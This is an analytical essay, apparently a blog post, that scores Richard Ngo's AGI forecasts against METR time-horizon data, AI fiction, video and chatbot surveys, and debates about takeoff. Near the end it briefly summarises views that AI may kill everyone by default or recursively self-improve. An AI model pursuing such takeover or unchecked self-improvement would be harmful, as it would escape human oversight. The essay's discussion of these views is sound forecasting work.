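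These calculations assume that the errors are independent and that the measured rate also holds for literary fiction. If the judges liked a mannered style that Pangram misclassifies as AI, false positives would cluster. But Pangram flagged none of the winners from before 2025, and literary judges' taste presumably did not change in the same year that AI prose improved.

The critic at The Argument also read the winning stories and found that the flagged ones were full of similes that made no sense when examined, while the comparisons in the others made sense and revealed something about the narrator. But the critic already knew which stories Pangram had flagged, which makes this finding less convincing. The judges' decision was closer to a blind test, since they chose the winners without knowing that any might be AI-written. Still, it would show only that AI can sometimes win. If hundreds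 of the entries came from AI, a few wins would be weak evidence about the usual quality of its fiction.

If Pangram is right about 2025, the short-story half of the forecast probably came true on the loose reading. It remains unproven on the strict reading, because a person could still have picked the best of many drafts and rewritten the weak parts of a "substantially AI-written" story, and because Ngo wrote "stories", plural. If the writers are telling the truth, these cases don't support either reading.

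The prediction about 50,000-word books is even harder to judge. "Publishable" is an easy standard to meet if self-publishing counts, since anyone can upload a manuscript, but a demanding one if a commercial publisher has to want the book. Concealment is again a problem in that case, because a writer who sells an AI's novel as their own has every reason to keep quiet. Length is an obstacle too. In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Byrnes gave following a very long fiction plot as an example of something that takes people a long time but is easy for AI. Inventing such a plot is harder, because every chapter limits what can happen in the next. The Epoch AI writer who abandoned a draft newsletter article after forty comments would have had far more trouble with a book. The forecast came true if self-publishing is enough, and is unproven otherwise.

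Ngo was right that the best humans would still be better than AI at writing novels. The New Statesman essay argues that AI has not yet produced even one clearly wonderful story or poem, let alone a *Ulysses*. Part of the problem is what the blogger Nostalgebraist, quoted in The Argument, calls a "narrow, repetitive, immediately recognizable style" that pairs abstract things with physical ones, such as griefs collected like stones. The New Statesman essay attributes the slow progress to the lack of a program that can reliably judge whether a model has written a masterpiece, whereas a model can practise chess or mathematics on its own because a program can check the result.

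### Films

The leading video generators of late 2025, such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, produced clips that lasted seconds. If the forecast requires five minutes of video from one continuous generation, it failed by a wide margin.

But people were already editing such clips into short films, some of them five minutes or longer. Suppose a film needs 30 ten-second clips, and each has a 95% chance of matching the others in its characters and setting. The chance that all 30 match on the first attempt is only about 21%. But an editor can replace each bad clip with a new one, so about 32 attempts are enough on average. The human then contributes by noticing what doesn't fit, which is a large part of making a film coherent.

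Even short clips had problems. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* required more than one clip that casual viewers would take for real footage, each at least five seconds long and showing an animal doing something harder than walking. The creator resolved it NO on 30 January 2026. In one submission a Dalmatian's legs passed through solid obstacles, and in another a mountain goat moved like a rag doll. A "wildlife documentary" made with Veo 3.1 had some of the best movement, but almost all of it was walking.

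Photographic realism is a higher standard than Ngo set, because a cartoon can be coherent without looking real. Legs that pass through solid objects are a failure of coherence in any style, but a film-maker can avoid them by leaving out scenes such as obstacle courses. The forecast came true only if a person is allowed to choose and assemble the clips. Ngo wrote that neural networks would "generate" the films, which suggests that he meant the network to do this too, so it is fairer to count the forecast as a miss.

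### Relationships with chatbots

The relationships forecast is about what people report, so only a survey can settle it. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so Ngo's figures correspond to about 13 million people with repeated romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot, and nearly 3 million with a strong emotional attachment to one. Li, Xu and colleagues cite press reports of users who became attached to chatbots, which show that such attachments occur but not how common they are.

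A survey's wording and sample make a large difference to whether it can test these forecasts. Ngo specified *multiple* interactions, so a question about whether someone has ever tried a romantic chatbot would also count people who tried one only once. If 12% of adults said yes to that question, the forecast would hold only if at least five in twelve of them had gone back. A question about using AI for "companionship" doesn't measure either figure, because it includes friendly conversation and because people can enjoy a chatbot's company without being strongly attached to it. Both figures are for all adults, so surveys of teenagers don't count, and a percentage of chatbot users needs converting. If 8% of users felt strongly attached and half of adults used chatbots, the relevant figure would be 4%.

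The 1% figure is especially hard to measure. In a random sample of 1,000 adults it amounts to ten people, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. Ten more respondents who tick boxes carelessly or as a joke could double it. The larger figure is less sensitive to such errors, though some people will not admit to a sexual conversation with a chatbot even in an anonymous survey.

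One half of the forecast could also come true without the other. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night as a friend counts towards the attachment figure but not the romantic one, while someone who uses it for erotic role-play may feel no attachment. Scoring the forecast fairly therefore requires both figures from a survey of adults questioned by the end of 2025. Anecdotes and sales figures for companion apps can't replace such a survey, and without one the forecast should not be counted as a hit or a miss.

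## Have his timelines and his views on takeoff held up?

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo wrote that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from 1-hour AGIs. He gave a growth rate only in the comments, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked how long it would be before AI could act coherently over several days. Ngo answered that *t*, the length of time in these labels, grows tenfold every 1.5 years, an answer he called "very haphazard". Starting from one second and counting about 10,000 seconds in a day, he put coherence over several days six to seven years away, in 2029 or 2030. He added that careful case studies could probably convince him to double or halve that 1.5-year figure.

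Tenfold growth in 18 months is a doubling every 5.4 months. At that rate, *t* would grow by a factor of 10^(2.75/1.5), or about 68, between the Twitter thread and the end of 2025. One second would become just over a minute, and one minute just over an hour.

Whether Ngo's statements agree therefore depends on the starting point. At his rate, going from one second to one hour takes 5.3 years, far more than "a couple", while going from one minute to one hour takes 2.7 years, which is close enough for a rough guess. But he counted from one second when he estimated coherence over days. If he had counted from one minute, 10,000 seconds would have been only 3.3 years away, in mid-2026.

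The slower version also conflicts with his list. Starting from one second, *t* reaches ten minutes in mid-2027, but he expected AI to beat any human at ten-minute computer tasks by the end of 2025. His own growth rate was a reason to doubt the office-work forecast, which later failed.

### METR's time horizons

The best data on growth in *t* come from METR, which introduced its time horizons in March 2025 and describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs a model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length *T* as 1/(1 + (*T*/*h*)^β). The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model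 has a 50% chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Period | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 21 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 14 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |
| Ngo's estimate | 165 days | 18 months |

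Ngo's rate, a doubling every 165 days, was faster than the long-run trend and slower than the recent one. It matches the doubling time since 2023 on METR's older set of tasks. On the newer set, the confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, so he was at worst slightly too cautious.

Growth rates are also the fairest comparison, because the horizons themselves are much less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Progress may still be uneven even when the growth rate is steady. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI,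 so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models made the harder jump in 2025, which makes that year's growth more impressive than the doubling time alone suggests.

Horizons reached one hour almost exactly when Ngo expected 1-hour AGI. METR estimates a 60-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025. But a model with a one-hour horizon completes only half of the one-hour tasks it tries, which is much easier than beating most experts at most cognitive tasks, as 1-hour AGI has to.

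GPT-5 can look like a 2-hour AGI or a 30-second AGI, depending on how reliable it has to be. The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would fail about 10% of ten-minute tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. The 30-second figure is only illustrative, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

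METR's tasks are also easier than most real work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR bases its human completion times on contractors who don't know the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but an experienced employee might need much less.

Ngo was therefore probably wrong about 1-hour AGI if he meant spring 2025. By December, when GPT-5.2 matched professionals on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, one could reasonably argue that AI had reached that level for tasks that end in a document, but not for operating ordinary software or for online errands, which Ngo had included among the one-hour tasks.

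### Plans that take several days

Ngo's forecast that the best humans would still be better than AI at robustly pursuing a plan over several days came true easily. In January, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. This was the longest time horizon METR had measured for a 2025 model, and even the top of the range is about a day and a half of office work.

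The lead shrank quickly in 2026. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

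These numbers are rougher than those for 2025. METR had warned that its previous tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest. The update added much longer tasks, but paying enough experts to spend weeks on each is expensive.

Ngo's forecast also included the word "robustly", and evidence from real workplaces is much less favourable to AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. METR's chart implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR side from models' scores on a general index of capabilities, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, and critics replied that staff may set AI some impossible tasks. But such errors would have to be enormous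 to explain a 33-fold gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The best humans therefore still seem better than AI at carrying out a plan over several days, except perhaps at writing software that a program can check. AI began doing multi-day tasks of that kind about three years before Ngo's date of 2029 or 2030. His date could still be right for work in general.

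### Kokotajlo's prediction of acceleration

Kokotajlo thought Ngo was wrong to expect a constant growth rate. He predicted *t* would grow slowly at first and then faster and faster, for two reasons. Once AI was very good at all 2,000-second tasks, he expected it to generalise to much longer ones with only a little more scaling and tuning. He also expected AI at that level to automate part of AI research, so that 10,000-second tasks would come sooner and speed up research again.

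He set out the disagreement in a table, with one column for his guess at Ngo's view and one for his own. His numbers are for AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks of the given length, so METR's much longer horizons do not refute either column. The growth since 2023, shown in brackets, is easier to compare.

| Spring of | Ngo, as Kokotajlo guessed | Kokotajlo | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
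| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| 2025 | 25 seconds (×25) | 100 seconds (×20) | 2 hours (o3, ×35) |
| 2026 | 100 seconds (×100) | 2,000 seconds (×400) | 12 hours (Opus 4.6, ×206) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds (×500) | Infinity | |

Growth up to spring 2026 falls between the two forecasts, and the interval for Opus 4.6 includes both. If models reached a 40-hour work week by November, growth since GPT-4 was about 690-fold, while Ngo's rate gives about 280-fold. In that case his forecast was too low, but only by about seven months of growth at his own rate. Kokotajlo had admitted in the thread that their views would not diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late".

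The evidence for the mechanism he proposed is better. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In that summary, METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

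Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product, so 2 to 3 times the output takes 4 to 9 times the labour with the same computing power. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

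Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of it. The acceleration is also hard to see in time horizons. In January METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the 3.6 months reported in November is about 110 days. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they do not show a slowdown, but they do not show the steepening curve Kokotajlo drew either. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) made up a sizable share of computing spending. That had not happened by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth each year.

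### Does the length of a task matter?

Kokotajlo accepted *t* as the right thing to measure, but Byrnes did not, because he thought the type of work matters more. Besides his lidar example, Byrnes imagined a skilled tinkerer who spends weeks taking apart and rebuilding a machine unlike anything on the internet. He thought the tinkerer could then suggest improvements in one second that no language model could match. He also expected unusual programming problems that take weeks of puzzling to stay beyond language-model assistants, "current and future".

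Ngo replied that Byrnes's example of an easy long task, summarising an enormous book, was harder than it looked. He argued that AI would soon write passable summaries but would take significantly longer to beat one that a typical expert could write in a month, because the expert would explore the book's ideas in the deep way Byrnes had described.

Byrnes was too pessimistic about programming if models can now finish week-long software tasks, although METR's tasks are better specified than the puzzles he had in mind. His general point has held up better. METR's November update included work that depends on judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models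 were worse than people at scoring arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 are, according to the same article, "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

Ngo had claimed only that AI would master tasks of the same length fairly close together in time. METR has found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, which supports his claim. However, it also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. At Ngo's rate, each order of magnitude takes 1.5 years, so a difference of three orders of magnitude would mean that AI masters some one-hour tasks four and a half years after others. With a gap that long, a single value of *t* would not describe a system well.

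### Takeoff and the date of AGI

Ngo's growth rate implies a date for 1-year AGI, the level at which he expected AI to beat humans at basically everything. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.2 million seconds. If *t* grows tenfold every 1.5 years, it reaches that length in mid-2033 starting from one second, or in late 2030 starting from one minute. These dates are very uncertain because of the range he allowed around the 1.5 years. Starting from one second, halving that figure gives 2028 and doubling it gives 2043.

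These dates are moderate by the standards of the time. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, three forecasters gave medians for when AI could automate 99% of remote jobs. Kokotajlo expected it in 4 years, Cotra in 13 and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI in 40. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but Erdil's median of about 2063 now looks much too late. If horizons keep growing tenfold each year from one work week, they will reach a working year in mid-2028. That horizon, like GPT-5's, would mean succeeding half the time on well-specified software tasks, so AGI in Ngo's sense would probably come later.

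His steady growth rate also bears on takeoff. In 2021 Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, to respond to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay on takeoff. Christiano argued that slightly weaker AI would transform the world before extremely powerful AI arrived. He therefore expected the world economy to double over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubled in one. Yudkowsky replied that small improvements can have sudden effects. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of human brains but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. He expected ordinary economic growth to continue until AI abruptly ended it.

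Ngo's framework is closer to Christiano's picture, because it treats AGI as a continuous spectrum and *t* as growing at a steady rate for years. Kokotajlo also linked the two, saying that his disagreement with Ngo was related to one he had with Christiano about how much training on long tasks AI would need. Ngo's view predicts the smooth rise in METR's horizons, but Yudkowsky's view allows it too, since he expected a break in AI's effects and not necessarily in its test scores. Christiano's test remains open, because the economy has not yet doubled within four years.

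The evidence from Anthropic makes a fast takeoff more likely than it seemed in 2023, but it does not settle whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats that question separately from how soon AI will reach that point. Davidson moved strongly towards an early date but only moderately towards an explosion of progress afterwards. Research sped up about twofold without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear at higher speeds, and if it does, Ngo's forecast of steady growth could describe the next few years better than Kokotajlo's forecast of infinity in 2027.

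### Other forecasts of 2025

Ngo's growth rate did better than most forecasts of 2025 that expected very fast progress. Applied to GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes, it gives about 4 hours by the end of the year, while METR's long-run trend gives about 2. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August, when GPT-5 reached a little over 2. A reader of tdo's post noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low because it stayed close to the long-run trend. But Ngo never offered his rate as a forecast of how long the software tasks that AI completes half the time would be, and his specific prediction about short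 computer tasks overestimated AI, as the more aggressive forecasts had.
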